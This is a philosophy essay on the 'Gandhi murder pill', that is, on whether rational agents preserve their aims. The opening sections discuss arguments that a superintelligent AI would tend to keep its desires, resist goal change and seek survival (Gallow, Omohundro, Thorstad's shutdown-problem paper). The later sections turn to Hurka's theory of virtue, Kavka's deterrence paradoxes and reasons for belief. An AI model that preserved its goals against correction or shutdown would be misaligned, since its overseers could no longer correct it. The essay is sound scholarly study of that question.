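Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are unknown to us. He represents her desires with a function that gives a number to each way the world could be, and treats that function as a random draw from all the possible ones. He then specifies a decision and asks which option Sia would probably choose if she were ideally rational. If she has *n* options, she is biased towards any option she has more than a 1/*n* chance of choosing, so with four options a 26 per cent chance would count.

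He finds that Sia is biased towards options that leave less to chance, options that preserve her desires, and options that give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as survival and acquiring resources.

An example shows why preserving desires might have an advantage. Tomorrow Sia will choose between two outcomes that she now values at 7 and 2. If she keeps her present desires, she will choose the outcome worth 7. If a drug gives her new desires unrelated to her present ones, she is equally likely to choose either outcome, so the average value by her present desires is 4.5. The average of any two values can't be higher than the larger one.

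But exceptions are easy to think of. In one of Gallow's cases, Sia repeatedly chooses between two buttons, and all she wants is to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing either button makes her want only to press the other. She could keep her present desire forever by always pressing the right button, but then she would never press the left one.

Gallow also warns that people won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire might help him with his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take. A pacifist might agree that his peaceful desires are useful and still not do much to protect them. If keeping them required ten years in a monastery, he might save more lives by working as a doctor and accepting some risk that his character would change.

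Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote an aim. On one kind of account, an action promotes an aim if it makes the aim more likely to be achieved. That doesn't specify what the action is compared with. Turning down the pill makes peace more likely than swallowing it would, but no more likely than if nobody had offered it.

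Gallow's result makes it less surprising that very different agents would keep their desires, but we can infer little from it about Gandhi, because his desires are not drawn at random and we know what the pill would replace them with. His instrumental reason to refuse is much stronger than a slight bias, because the new desire directly opposes the old one.

### The timing problem

The arguments so far assume that an agent who gives up an aim for nothing has made a mistake about means. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). People who expect any rational agent to keep its aims rely on means-rationality alone, since they allow that the agent's ends could be anything.

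Suppose Gandhi plans to lead a peace march on Saturday. On Friday night he takes a pill that removes the aim, and on Saturday he stays in bed. By Saturday he no longer aims to march, so he isn't neglecting the means to any aim he has. On Friday he did have the aim, but he hadn't yet failed to achieve it. Southan, Ward and Semler conclude that dropping an aim does not in itself mean failing to take a required means to an aim one has.

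They accept that keeping an aim usually makes a person more likely to achieve it, and deny only that instrumental rationality requires keeping it. So even if they are right, Gandhi's concern for the victims can fully explain why he refuses the murder pill. But we could no longer say that another pacifist who took the pill must have reasoned badly about means.

The natural reply is that Gandhi makes his mistake on Friday night, when he takes the pill. He still wants the march to take place and knows that it won't unless he goes on wanting it, so he is giving up a necessary means to an aim he still has. Southan and his co-authors anticipate this reply. They agree that it would normally be irrational for him to destroy something he will need, such as his train ticket to the march, but they make an exception for the aim itself, because he will no longer have it when the failure occurs.

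That explanation seems to excuse too much. A dying woman wants her niece to have her house, and knows that the state will take it unless she signs a will. If she doesn't bother to sign, she neglects the means to her aim. Yet the state will take the house only after her death, when she no longer has any aims. If her failure to sign is irrational, Gandhi can't be excused merely because he will have lost his aim by Saturday. Southan and his co-authors might answer that she dies with her aim whereas he abandons his. But they would then need to explain why abandoning an aim is an excuse, and they couldn't do that by pointing to when the aim is frustrated.

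The timing argument is much more plausible for a desire for coffee than for Gandhi's wish that nobody ever die by violence. A man who wants a coffee at four o'clock usually wants it only if he will still want it then, so he loses nothing if a pill removes his taste for coffee at three. Gandhi's wish isn't conditional in this way. It refers to all future times, including those at which he may no longer have it, and people would still be killed if he stopped caring about them. A realistic agent's present utility function also assigns value to the entire future, including the years in which the agent might have a different utility function.

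Southan and his co-authors can get some support from philosophers who treat instrumental rationality as a kind of coherence. Someone is incoherent if he intends to run a marathon, believes that he must train for it, and doesn't intend to train. He can become coherent by training or by giving up his plan to run, and coherence alone doesn't favour either. By the same standard, a pacifist could remain coherent by giving up pacifism.

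But a decision depends on more than coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes what it would be coherent for someone to do from what he has reason to do. On theories that base reasons on value, the lives of Gandhi's neighbours give him a reason to refuse the pill whether or not he could take it coherently. On theories that base reasons on desires, he also has a reason to refuse, because when he is offered the pill, he wants them to live.

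Another reply draws on an older idea, which Andreou discusses in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum argues that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. An author who wants to finish a book may take any particular day off, since no single day makes a difference, but she acts irrationally if she takes every day off. So Gandhi could have acted irrationally from Friday to Saturday even if he was never irrational at any one moment. However, the author wants to finish her book the whole time, while Gandhi stops wanting to march halfway through, so Tenenbaum's point helps only if we can also criticise someone for how he came to lose an aim.

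The disagreement may be about what it is to have an aim. If wanting something means being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, a man who swallows the pill for no benefit, knowing that it will ruin the march, can't have wanted the march very much to begin with. Southan and his co-authors need a sense in which someone can have an aim without caring whether he will keep pursuing it. People do have some plans like that, such as a vague intention to watch a film tonight, but a committed pacifist's concern for human life isn't like that.

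### Two killings against 200 lives

Even if people have good instrumental reasons to keep an aim, they may have better ones to give it up. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, cites Gallow, Sharadin and the timing problem as objections to arguments like Omohundro's, and adds one that doesn't depend on timing. Surviving may help an agent achieve one of its goals, but it doesn't follow that surviving serves its goals taken together, because some may conflict with survival. The same is true of keeping an aim, and sometimes an agent can best achieve even a single aim by losing it.

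Suppose someone makes Gandhi a different offer. The pill will lead him to kill two people, but if he agrees to take it, a donor will first give $1 million to a charity. We'll assume the charity saves one life for every $5,000, so the donation will save 200 people. If he refuses, the donor will keep the money and those 200 people will die.

- Take the pill: 2 people die.
- Refuse the pill: 200 people die.

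If Gandhi minds only how many people die, he takes the pill, because 198 fewer people will die. He can still care about life as much as he did when he refused the ordinary pill. In both cases he judges the future by his present aims, but this pill comes with a donation, so taking it serves those aims better than refusing, even though he will lose them. He should insist that the donor pay first, since after taking the pill he might no longer care whether the charity got the money.

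This is like Omohundro's case of the poor system that accepts payment. It doesn't contradict the proof about realistic agents, because Everitt and colleagues assume that the world can't respond to an agent's self-modification. Nobody in their model can reward an agent for changing its aims, so the proof doesn't cover the donor's offer.

Someone who cares only about the number of deaths might still have doubts about the offer. He may not trust the charity, but if it has more than a 1 per cent chance of saving all 200 people, he should expect it to save more than two. He may suspect that he would kill more than two people, but he should refuse only if he expects to kill more than 200. He might also object that the pill would end his work as a peacemaker. If that work would have saved another 300 people, taking the pill would lead to 302 deaths and save 200 people, so he should refuse. To rule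 this out, we can say that he has retired.

A pacifist might also count only violent deaths. If the charity treats malaria, the donation prevents no violent deaths, and he will refuse because the pill adds two killings. We can avoid this problem by having the charity protect villages from massacres instead.

If Gandhi accepts all these conditions and still refuses, he can't be refusing only because he minds how many people die. His other reason might be that he objects to killing people himself, so his refusal doesn't show that he objects to wanting to kill.

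### Killing by one's own hand

A man who is determined not to kill anyone has an instrumental reason to keep his peaceful desires, because the pill would lead him to kill. His aim is about his own actions rather than the total number of deaths, but it is still a first-order desire, and like other such desires it gives him a reason to avoid changes that would undermine it. So goal preservation can explain why he refuses the pill even when 200 lives are at stake. He might not care at all whether he wants to kill, as long as he never does it.

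This explanation is a serious possibility, since the experiments with pretend attacks suggest that many people are averse to performing violent acts. The aversion would have to be strong in this case. If Gandhi counts each killing by his own hand as the victim's death plus some number of extra deaths, that number must be more than 99 for him to refuse. Two killings would then count for more than 200 deaths.

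To separate the two objections, we can vary who does the killing and what Gandhi wants. In each of these offers, two people die if he accepts and 200 die if he refuses:

| Offer | Does he kill? | Does he want to kill? |
|---|---|---|
| The courier who brings the donation will cause a crash that kills two people | No | No |
| He must shoot two people, without taking any pill | Yes | No |
| He takes the pill and stays locked in a cell until it wears off, and the courier's crash kills two people | No | Yes |

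If Gandhi turns down the first offer, he may object to any bargain that costs lives, and his answers to the other two will tell us little. If he accepts it and would spend a day in the cell wanting to kill, but won't shoot anyone, he objects to killing by his own hand. If he accepts it and would shoot two people, though with horror, but refuses the cell, he objects to the desire to kill.

He might accept all three offers and still refuse the original pill. Perhaps he could bear to kill reluctantly, or to want to kill without doing it, but couldn't bear to become someone who kills because he wants to. He would then be objecting to the combination of killing and wanting to kill, and neither a rule against killing nor a wish for peaceful desires would fully describe that objection.

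In the cell case, Gandhi faces the same kind of choice as the paralysed man, but with far more at stake than an itch. If he refuses, he lets 198 more people die to avoid a day of wanting to kill. If he accepts, he may still object to the desire for its own sake, but not enough to let those people die. The cell case therefore tests how strongly he objects to the desire, and the itch case is a better test of whether he objects at all.

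## Judging whether the attitude is good in itself, and how good

Gandhi may value not wanting to kill for its own sake, but someone might also avoid cracks in the pavement for its own sake. To show that Gandhi's attitude is good in itself, we need a reason that doesn't apply equally to avoiding cracks.

### Hating an evil and loving it

The obvious difference is that killing is evil and cracks are not. Several philosophers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, including Franz Brentano, G. E. Moore and W. D. Ross, built a theory on this kind of difference. The philosopher Thomas Hurka (2010), in *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*, defends a version that he calls the higher-level account of virtue. He starts from things that are good or evil whatever anyone's attitude to them may be, such as pleasure and pain, and adds four claims about attitudes:

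- Loving a good for itself is good.
- Hating an evil for itself is good.
- Loving an evil for itself is evil.
- Hating a good for itself is evil.

Loving something, in this sense, means wanting it, pursuing it or taking pleasure in it. Hating something means wanting it not to exist, trying to prevent it or being pained by it. Compassion is good because it is hatred of another person's pain, and malice is evil because it is love of that pain.

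If a violent death is an evil, then Gandhi's hatred of killing is good in itself, and a desire to kill for killing's sake is evil in itself. This holds even for the paralysed man, because the value of his attitude depends on what he wants, not on what results. The argument does not show that attitudes towards cracks are good or evil in themselves.

The words "for itself" exclude desires to kill only as a means. A resistance fighter may want to shoot a guard only so that the prisoners will go free, and may still hate the guard's death. If the pill gave Gandhi a desire of that kind, it would make him more dangerous without making him love an evil.

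"Not wanting to kill" is also a poor description of what is good in Gandhi. A man in a coma doesn't want to kill, and neither does someone who would watch a murder with indifference. Hurka considers it a vice to be indifferent to a great evil or to hate it far too weakly. He imagines a soldier who helps to liberate a concentration camp and is about as distressed by it as he would be by a friend's hangnail. *Vices as Higher-level Evils* (2001) uses the same account to distinguish malice, which is love of an evil, from callousness, which is indifference to it. So a pill that merely stopped Gandhi from caring about killing would also take away something good and leave a vice in its place.

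Gandhi doesn't need moral opinions to have the good attitude. Hurka allows that a person may avoid lying because he thinks it wrong or simply because he dislikes untruthfulness, and counts both attitudes as virtuous. Hurka also extends the account to theories on which some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. If killing an innocent person is such an act, an aversion to doing it is good, as is any concern about how many people die.

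The account also covers second-order desires. Since loving an evil is evil, hating that love is good, so Gandhi's wish not to want to kill is good in itself. But such a wish can't fully make up for the desire it opposes. Hurka argues in *Value Theory* that it can't be better to have a vicious impulse and be ashamed of it than to have neither the impulse nor the shame. A pacifist who swallowed the pill and then loathed his new desire would recover only part of the value he had lost.

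### Why anyone should believe it

The main support for these claims comes from judgements about cases. Most people think that a torturer's enjoyment of his victim's screams makes things worse. If pleasure were the only good and pain the only evil, his enjoyment would make the world slightly better than if the screams bored him.

Hurka also compares two imaginary worlds. In one, natural conditions are good and people live very pleasantly, but no one cares about anyone else. In the other, resources are scarcer and there is some disease, but people are pleased by each other's happiness. Their concern makes them happier than they would otherwise be, but still less happy than people in the first world. Anyone who would rather create the second world seems to think that concern for others is worth having apart from the happiness it brings.

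Hurka thinks the torturer's enjoyment is good as pleasure and evil as malice, and that the evil usually outweighs the good. He likewise thinks pain at a friend's injury is good as compassion but bad as pain, which would explain why people sometimes hide their injuries from their friends. Hiller (2012), in *The Unusual Logic of Hurka's Recursive Account*, finds it odd that one state could be both good and evil. One of his alternatives keeps the claim that pleasure in an evil is evil but drops the claims about hating. All pain is then simply bad, and sympathetic pain may seem good only because it tends to accompany things that are good, such as wishing the sufferer well.

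On this alternative, the pill would still do harm by making Gandhi delight in killing. But ending his distress at other people's murders would take away nothing good, so he would lose less by taking the pill. The difference may be small, because Hiller considers only pleasures and pains. On his view, Gandhi's desire that nobody be killed could still be good, even if Gandhi's distress is not.

### Virtue as whatever has good effects

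The philosopher Julia Driver holds that a character trait is a virtue only if it systematically has good effects. On her view, hatred of killing would be a virtue because people who hate killing cause fewer deaths. If pacifists' refusal to resist regularly led to massacres of their neighbours, hatred of killing would not be a virtue, however admirable it looked.

Driver can explain much of our reaction to the paralysed man. She judges traits by their usual effects, and desires like his new one usually get people killed, so she can call it a vice even though he is harmless. But if only effects matter, she can't say that his last hour goes worse because he spends it wanting to kill.

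Hurka argues instead that good motives and good acts usually go together because they have a common source. Smokers drink more than non-smokers, for example, but a fondness for parties could lead to both habits without either causing the other. The evil of a violent death likewise makes it both right to prevent one and good to hate one. A person who hates violent deaths will therefore tend to prevent them, and we can explain this without defining virtue by its results.

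Someone can still do the right thing from a bad motive. Hurka borrows Henry Sidgwick's example of a prosecutor who is right to prosecute a criminal but does so out of personal malice. That case doesn't count against Driver, who can reply that malice usually does harm. A better test reverses the usual effects, as in an imaginary country where daydreaming about murder uses up people's violent impulses, so that those who relish the idea of killing kill less often than anyone else. Driver would have to call the relish a virtue there, while Hurka could call it an evil that is worth having for its effects. Hurka's description seems more natural, since one can be glad that a vice is useful and still think it a vice.

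Someone could also accept Driver's definition of virtue and keep Hurka's four claims. Moore seems to have done something like this. He identified virtues by the right acts they lead to, and he also thought that loving and hating could be good or evil in themselves. If these views are consistent, deciding which traits count as virtues won't settle whether Gandhi's attitude is good in itself.

### An evolutionary explanation

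All this relies on judgements about torturers and imaginary worlds, and those judgements may have an explanation unrelated to their truth. Wiegman and Dale (2024), in *The co-evolution of virtue and desert*, argue that natural selection would have led people to value good character for its own sake even if it were valuable only for its results.

They rely on models of indirect reciprocity, in which an individual who helps others earns a reputation that leads third parties to help him. Reef fish behave roughly like this with cleaner wrasse, small fish that eat their parasites. A wrasse sometimes cheats by biting healthy flesh, and fish that see this happen become less willing to let that wrasse clean them.

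In a simple computer model, each player earns a point by making a donation, and selective players donate only to those whose score is high enough. But a player who refuses to help a cheat misses out on a point, which gives players who help everyone an advantage over selective ones. Once players who help everyone are common, cheats can exploit them. Ohtsuki and Iwasa therefore studied 256 more elaborate rules for assigning reputations, which take into account who received the help. Only eight could keep cooperation high against rival strategies. Under all eight, a player is judged good for helping a good player and bad for refusing to, and a good player who refuses to help a bad one is judged good.

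Wiegman and Dale point out that this resembles Hurka's requirement that attitudes match the value of their objects. Players who follow such a rule judge one another without first working out who benefits. Some evidence suggests that people start doing this early. In one experiment, ten-month-old infants looked longer, a sign of surprise, when someone who had divided strawberries unfairly received a reward.

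In an example from Wiegman and Dale, you are convinced that your friend Monica is a robot, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. She may still be a robot, but your conviction is no longer evidence that she is. Likewise, if natural selection would have made good character seem valuable in itself whether or not it was, its seeming so is poor evidence that it is.

They acknowledge that this doesn't show that Hurka's claims are false, and that it doesn't affect theories on which a thing has worth because someone wants it for its own sake. They also acknowledge a large gap between strategies in a computer model and human intuitions, though they expect researchers to close it.

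The gap is especially wide in the paralysed man's case. Players in the models earn reputations by what they do to one another, and he does nothing. Nobody will ever learn of his desire, so it can't affect his reputation either. Wiegman and Dale could reply that once people had the habit of judging character, they applied it even where it served no purpose. That is plausible, but it goes beyond anything in the models.

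Natural selection also explains why people think pain and death are bad. If an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that hating killing is good, it may equally discredit the belief that killing is bad, and Gandhi would have no reason to care about the victims either. Wiegman and Dale answer that they have given specific evidence about beliefs in virtue and desert, and that nobody has done so for moral beliefs in general. This reply seems inadequate, because the usefulness of avoiding injury is at least as well established as the history of reputation. A better answer is that anyone in severe pain can tell directly that it is bad, whereas nobody perceives the goodness of a peaceful will in this way. So the evolutionary argument makes Hurka's claims about attitudes less secure than the claim that pain is bad.

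### Caring about clean hands

Even if a peaceful will is good in itself, there may be something wrong with a man who worries about his own. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed the charge of moral self-indulgence, which people make against someone who refuses to do something distasteful when others will suffer for the refusal. Such a person may say that evil will no doubt come about, but at least not through him. His critics reply that he cares about his own virtue as if it were a possession.

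Gandhi is open to this charge if he refuses the day in the locked cell, because 198 more people will die so that he can keep a peaceful will. The charge doesn't apply when he is paralysed and gives up only the relief of an itch, since nobody else suffers for his choice. It therefore concerns how much he cares about his own will compared with other people's lives, and doesn't show that he is wrong to care about his will at all.

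Hurka's account can explain what is wrong with self-indulgence. He holds that an ideally virtuous person cares about things in proportion to their value, and that a large enough disproportion is a vice. A selfish man cares much more about his own small pleasures than about other people's large ones. A self-indulgent pacifist makes a similar error if he cares more about his virtue than about the lives at stake, and his virtue is the smaller good. This explanation depends on the principle that attitudes should be proportionate to value, and philosophers dispute that principle. Pinsent, in *Commentary*, calls a paper by Glen Pettigrove a powerful attack on it. One reason to doubt it is that a mother may rightly love her son far more than a stranger's son who is equally valuable. But even if the principle fails, hating killing could still be good.

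We can test whether a pacifist values a peaceful will as good in itself or because it is his own. Suppose either Gandhi or two strangers must take the pill and spend a day in a locked cell. If murderous desires are evil in themselves, it is worse for two people to have them than for one, so Gandhi has a reason to take the pill himself. If he would rather the strangers took it, he is concerned about his own will. He needn't be ashamed of that, since people may care more about their own characters, just as they care more about their own children. But he can't justify his preference merely by saying that a peaceful will is good in itself.

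It may also seem strange for a good person to count his own goodness among his reasons for a decision. Hurka shows that counting the goodness of his present motives would almost never change what he decides. Suppose Gandhi can save either ten people or six. Saving ten is better, and wanting to save ten is also the better motive. If he adds the value of the motive to the value of the lives, saving ten is still the better option, only by a wider margin.

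Future motives are different. Hurka considers someone who can develop his character in a way that will make him either more compassionate or happier in later years. The value of compassion may then be the deciding reason. Gandhi faces a similar choice, because whether he takes the pill will determine what he wants afterwards. He can reasonably count the value of his later attitude, provided he gives it its proper weight.

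### Horror at the deed

A person's refusal to kill can also be about the act itself, with no thought of their own purity. In *Moral Horror and the Sacred*, the philosopher Robert Adams describes a horror people feel at deeds such as murder, rape and torture. He says this feeling is primarily about what is done to the victims rather than about breaking a rule.

Adams doesn't think the amount of harm explains our horror. A woman might suffer as much from losing her doctoral research to a malicious computer crime as from being raped, yet the computer crime isn't horrifying in the same way. Killing can also horrify us when we doubt that death was a misfortune for the person killed. Adams thinks such acts horrify us because they violate something sacred. He understands this in religious terms, as an attack on an image of God, but he thinks people who don't believe in God also have reason to take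 the sense of the sacred seriously. On his view, an act violates a person only if it attacks her seriously and directly. Theft usually doesn't, because it damages what she has rather than the person herself.

Adams treats the feeling of horror as a fallible sign of an objective fact. He mentions that revulsion has led to the persecution of homosexuals, and argues that other people's revulsion at consensual relationships between adults is not evidence of a violation, because those relationships attack nobody. The participants in Cushman's experiment who recoiled from drawing a rubber knife across a man's throat had a similar reaction to an act that violated no one.

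For Gandhi, this horror supports the wish not to kill. Adams deliberately leaves aside the question of what it would be horrible to be, so he gives no direct reason to object to a murderous desire that never leads to action. But he gives an indirect one, because he considers horror an essential part of any humane response to certain acts, and finds it chilling that the Nazis suppressed it with a pretence of scientific rationality. If he is right, a man who has lost his horror of murder has lost a fitting response to it, even if he never meets a murderer.

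How Gandhi comes to take the pill matters too. Adams counts using force or deceit to give someone a mind-altering drug as a violation of that person. Having a machine put the pill on the paralysed man's tongue would therefore violate him if he had no way of blinking. Adams also thinks that lasting psychological damage can violate even a person who consents to it. A pill that made Gandhi murderous for life might count as such damage, but one that wore off in an hour probably wouldn't.

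### How much the attitude is worth

Ross thought that no amount of pleasure could equal the value of virtue (*The Right and the Good*, 1930). If he was right, Gandhi should never give up his hatred of killing to make people more comfortable, however many people would benefit.

Hurka finds it hard to believe that virtue is infinitely more valuable than pleasure. If it were, a virtuous woman who suffered agonising pain throughout her life would still have an overwhelmingly good life, and the agony would barely detract from it. Her life would even have been worse if she had been slightly less virtuous and spent it in ecstasy.

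He also thinks he can explain part of the ranking's appeal. Whatever act is right, a person can almost always do it from the best motive available to him, so it can almost never be right to choose a worse motive now. This doesn't make virtue worth more than anything one could gain by giving it up, though one might infer that it does. In the example of saving ten people or six, the best motive and the best act go together because both depend on the value of the lives, and they would do so even if the motive had very little value of its own.

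In any case, Ross's ranking wouldn't necessarily require Gandhi to refuse when lives are at stake. Ross placed virtue above pleasure, but murder victims lose not only future pleasure but also whatever virtue and knowledge they would have had, which Ross also counted as goods. If Gandhi gives up his good attitude to save 200 people, he may preserve far more virtue than he loses.

Hurka holds that virtue is a lesser good, meaning that an attitude always has less value than the thing it is directed at. Compassion for someone's pain is good, but less good than the pain is bad. Otherwise it could be better for a person to suffer and receive compassion than not to suffer at all.

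Some philosophers reject this comparison. *Virtue is a Great Moral Good* defends the Aristotelian view that virtue has a different kind of value from the one consequentialists find in states of affairs, and in some sense a greater one. If a difference in kind rules out a common scale, Gandhi cannot subtract the loss of his attitude from the value of the lives he saves. He would then need another way to decide whether to take the pill.

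### Whether Hurka's limit protects the victims

If we do use a single scale, we can count a death as −100, hating it as +20 and liking it as −20. These figures are only illustrations, but they obey Hurka's limit, because 20 is less than 100. If Gandhi takes the pill, he exchanges an attitude worth +20 for one worth −20, a loss of 40. If taking it prevents one death, the gain is 100. He should take it, and the world will be better by 60.

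The limit does not guarantee this result. An attitude to a death always counts for less than the death, but this applies to each attitude separately, and the exchange involves two. Suppose hating a death counts as +60 and liking it as −60. Each is smaller in size than the death's 100, but the exchange makes things worse by 120, which is more than the death does. The following table compares the two outcomes for different values of the attitudes.

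| Value of each attitude, for or against | He refuses: one person dies and he hates it | He takes the pill: nobody dies and he likes killing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −80 | −20 |
| 50 | −50 | −50 |
| 60 | −40 | −60 |

In the last row, Gandhi should let a stranger die to keep his own attitude. Hurka's limit permits this, though it seems to be the sort of result the limit is meant to exclude. His argument about compassion rules out preferring pain with compassion to no pain and no compassion, but it doesn't rule out preferring a death that Gandhi hates to no death and a Gandhi who likes killing.

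A stricter limit would prevent this. *Value Theory* supposes, as an example, that an attitude can have up to half the value of its object. If half were the maximum, the loss from the exchange could be at most 100, and saving one life would always at least make up for it. But Hurka doesn't argue for that figure. One could also require that the difference in value between the best and worst attitudes to an evil always be smaller than the evil. Someone who thinks that a stranger's life matters more than the state of Gandhi's desires has a good reason to add such a rule.

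Even then, the rule would compare an attitude only with its own object. Hurka uses the half-value example to show that virtue can outweigh other things. If attitudes can have half the value of their objects, wanting another person to have ten units of pleasure can be worth five, which is more than one unit of pleasure for oneself. The same reasoning applies to evils. The death of a whole city is an enormous evil, so wishing for it could be worse than one actual death without breaking the rule. How bad the pill's effect on Gandhi would be therefore depends on how many people it makes him want to kill.

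How good the attitude is may also depend on how long it lasts. Hurka thinks virtue belongs primarily to particular states of mind rather than to lasting traits. Suppose each day of hating killing counts as only +1 and each day of liking it as −1. A pill that turns hating into liking for a year then makes things worse by 730, more than seven deaths would, although each day's attitude matters very little compared with a death. Hurka could avoid this result by treating the whole year as one attitude with one value. He could also question whether the days should be added up, since he points out that adding value over time has strange results elsewhere. For example, it ranks a long enough life that was barely good at any moment above a shorter one that was wonderful throughout.

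None of these difficulties makes it reasonable to let 198 people die for the sake of one day in the cell, unless we give the attitude a very high value. The extra deaths count as −19,800, and at the original figures the exchange loses 40. But this answer depends on the low figure of 20, which Hurka's limit alone does not provide.

### Intending to kill in order to prevent it

In the cases so far, Gandhi acquired the desire to kill in return for something else, such as a donation. Gregory Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) describes situations in which being ready to kill would itself save lives. His main example is a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, even though retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and would be wrong.

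A smaller case is easier to calculate. Raiders will probably massacre a village of 200 people. They will be deterred only if they know that Gandhi will respond by killing 200 of their innocent relatives. He is a hopeless liar and can't bluff, so he would have to actually intend to do it. That intention would cut the chance of a massacre from 90 per cent to 1 per cent, but if the raiders came anyway, he would carry out the threat.

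- Without the intention: 0.9 × 200 = 180 expected deaths
- With the intention: 0.01 × (200 + 200) = 4 expected deaths

Sincerely intending to kill would save 176 people on average. Yet most people accept what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend to do what you know is wrong. If a man intends to kill his neighbour the next time the neighbour insults him, we think he is about as bad as a murderer, even if the insult never comes.

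Kavka argues that the principle fails for intentions whose purpose is to deter. People usually intend to do something because they want to do it or want its results. Someone who forms a deterrent intention wants neither the act nor its results. He wants to have the intention because of its effect on other people, and if it works he will never act on it. He may strongly want not to carry out the threat. So it can be right to intend an act that it would be wrong to perform.

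This leads Kavka to a second paradox, which is that a rational and morally good person can't form the intention to retaliate even when he ought to. He knows that once the massacre has happened, there will be conclusive reasons not to kill the relatives. If he doesn't accept those reasons as conclusive for him, he isn't moral, and if he accepts them but is still disposed to kill, he isn't rational. He can promise himself to retaliate, but that is only trying to form the intention. Kavka calls him "a captive in the prison of his own virtue", because he can form the intention only by becoming less moral or less rational.

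If the murder pill makes Gandhi want to kill the raiders' relatives, he will have no trouble intending to do so, and the village will probably be safe. Whether he should take it depends on the value of the attitude he would lose, which is not wanting to kill.

Someone who judges both acts and traits by their effects will tell him to take it, because they value 176 lives more than a peaceful will that has become useless. Driver could add that a readiness to kill innocent people is still a vice, since it usually does harm, but that would not be a reason for him to refuse here.

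On Hurka's account, whether Gandhi should take the pill depends on how much value an attitude has relative to its object. The pill would make him want 200 deaths, which count as −20,000. If an attitude has a fifth of its object's value, as in the original figures, hating those deaths is worth 4,000 and liking them −4,000. Switching from one to the other loses 8,000 and saves lives worth 17,600, so he should take the pill. If an attitude has half its object's value, the switch loses 20,000 and he should refuse. The loss would be much smaller if the pill gave him only the resolve to retaliate and left him hating the thought of it, because he wouldn't love the deaths for themselves.

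On Ross's ranking of virtue above pleasure, Gandhi shouldn't trade his virtue for the villagers' pleasure. But the 200 villagers also stand to lose their own future virtue, and on these grounds he could take the pill. For Adams, the worst horror would be the retaliation, which will probably never happen. But he also says that a sufficiently serious and alarming threat of assault can itself violate a person. If the relatives know what Gandhi intends, there is something horrible in the plan even if it works, though Adams doesn't think such reasons are always decisive.

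Kavka assumes that one should do what is most useful when the alternative is a disaster involving grave injustice, so long as the risk of doing something inherently evil is small. He designed this assumption to be acceptable to people who believe that killing the innocent is always wrong. They could accept the pill in Gandhi's case, because there is only a 1 per cent chance that he will kill anyone. To forbid it, they would need a further prohibition, such as the ban Kavka mentions on deliberately making oneself less virtuous.

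## Deciding what to do when the thing to be kept is a belief

Gandhi can't intend to kill the raiders' relatives, because he believes that killing them would be wrong. Suppose a pill would convince him that it is right to avenge a massacre by killing the perpetrators' relatives. He could then sincerely intend to do it, and on the earlier figures his intention would save 176 lives on average. Saving those lives is a strong reason to take the pill, but it is no evidence that such revenge is right.

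This difficulty arises for beliefs but not for enjoyment, because beliefs should be based on evidence. If a man wishes he enjoyed gardening and a drug makes him enjoy it, he needn't ask whether his enjoyment is correct. A woman may long to believe that her missing brother is alive, but her longing makes it no more likely that he is. If she realised that she believed it only because she longed to, she would have good reason to doubt it.

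### A bribe to believe

Suppose a rich man offers Gandhi £1 million for a hospital if he sincerely believes, by midnight, that the Moon is made of chalk, and a reliable brain scanner will check whether he does. Gandhi has an excellent reason to want this belief but no reason to think it is true.

Parfit's *Rationality and Reasons* (2001) distinguishes two kinds of reasons for desires. *Object-given* reasons come from facts about what a person wants, and *state-given* reasons come from facts about his wanting it. If a friend is in pain, the badness of her pain is an object-given reason to want it to end. If she would find our sympathy comforting, that is a state-given reason to want the same thing.

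Parfit imagines knowing that he will be tortured tomorrow. He might be better off if he wanted to be tortured, since he would then look forward to it happily. This could make it rational for him to give himself the desire, even though the desire itself would still be irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality".

In *The right and the wrong kind of reasons*, Gertken and Kiesewetter survey how philosophers have extended the distinction to other attitudes. Evidence that the Moon is made of chalk would be a truth-related reason to believe it. The £1 million is at most a reason of what many philosophers call the "wrong kind". The classic example is Pascal's Wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the belief has infinite expected utility. Heuer observes in *The Relevance of the Wrong Kind of Reasons* that the prospect of winning the wager doesn't seem to be the right kind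 of reason for believing that God exists.

Philosophers disagree about whether a bribe can be a reason to believe something. Some say it can, although it has nothing to do with whether the belief is true. Sceptics say it is only a reason to want the belief or to try to acquire it, and Persson defends a view of this kind in *Primary and Secondary Reasons*. The sceptics' main argument starts from Joseph Raz's principle that a fact is a reason for a response only if someone could respond for that reason. Gandhi could visit a hypnotist for the money, but he couldn't simply believe for the money. People can, however, act directly for reasons of this kind. In an example from Gertken and Kiesewetter, a demon threatens to torture a chess player unless she makes an incorrect move, and she can easily make the move because of the threat.

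Both sides can agree that the bribe is irrelevant to what the Moon is made of. Pamela Hieronymi explains this by holding that the right reasons for an attitude bear on a question that a person settles by forming the attitude. Someone who settles whether the Moon is made of chalk forms a belief about it. The £1 million bears only on whether it would be good to believe that the Moon is made of chalk, and Gandhi can think it would be good without believing it.

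However, state-given reasons are not always the wrong kind. Mark Schroeder's *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons* argues that equating state-given reasons with reasons of the wrong kind fails to account for good reasons *against* forming a belief. For example, a juror who learns that another witness will testify tomorrow has a good reason not to make up her mind today. This reason concerns the timing of her belief and is not evidence for or against the defendant. But it is unlike a bribe, because waiting makes her more likely to reach the right verdict.

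Like the £1 million, the 176 lives are a reason for Gandhi to want to believe that revenge is right, and possibly to take a pill that would make him believe it. Likewise, if a country is safer when its citizens believe that killing is wrong, that is a reason to teach them that, but it doesn't show that they are right. By contrast, the fact that killing deprives people of their lives does bear on whether it is wrong.

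Some moral theories allow the benefits of a belief to count as evidence for it. On one such theory, an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would do the most good if people generally accepted them. The benefits of believing that killing is wrong then help to make killing wrong, so they are evidence for the belief. But only the benefits of general acceptance count, so what Gandhi alone would gain or lose by holding the belief is still irrelevant.

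### What the pill leaves unchanged

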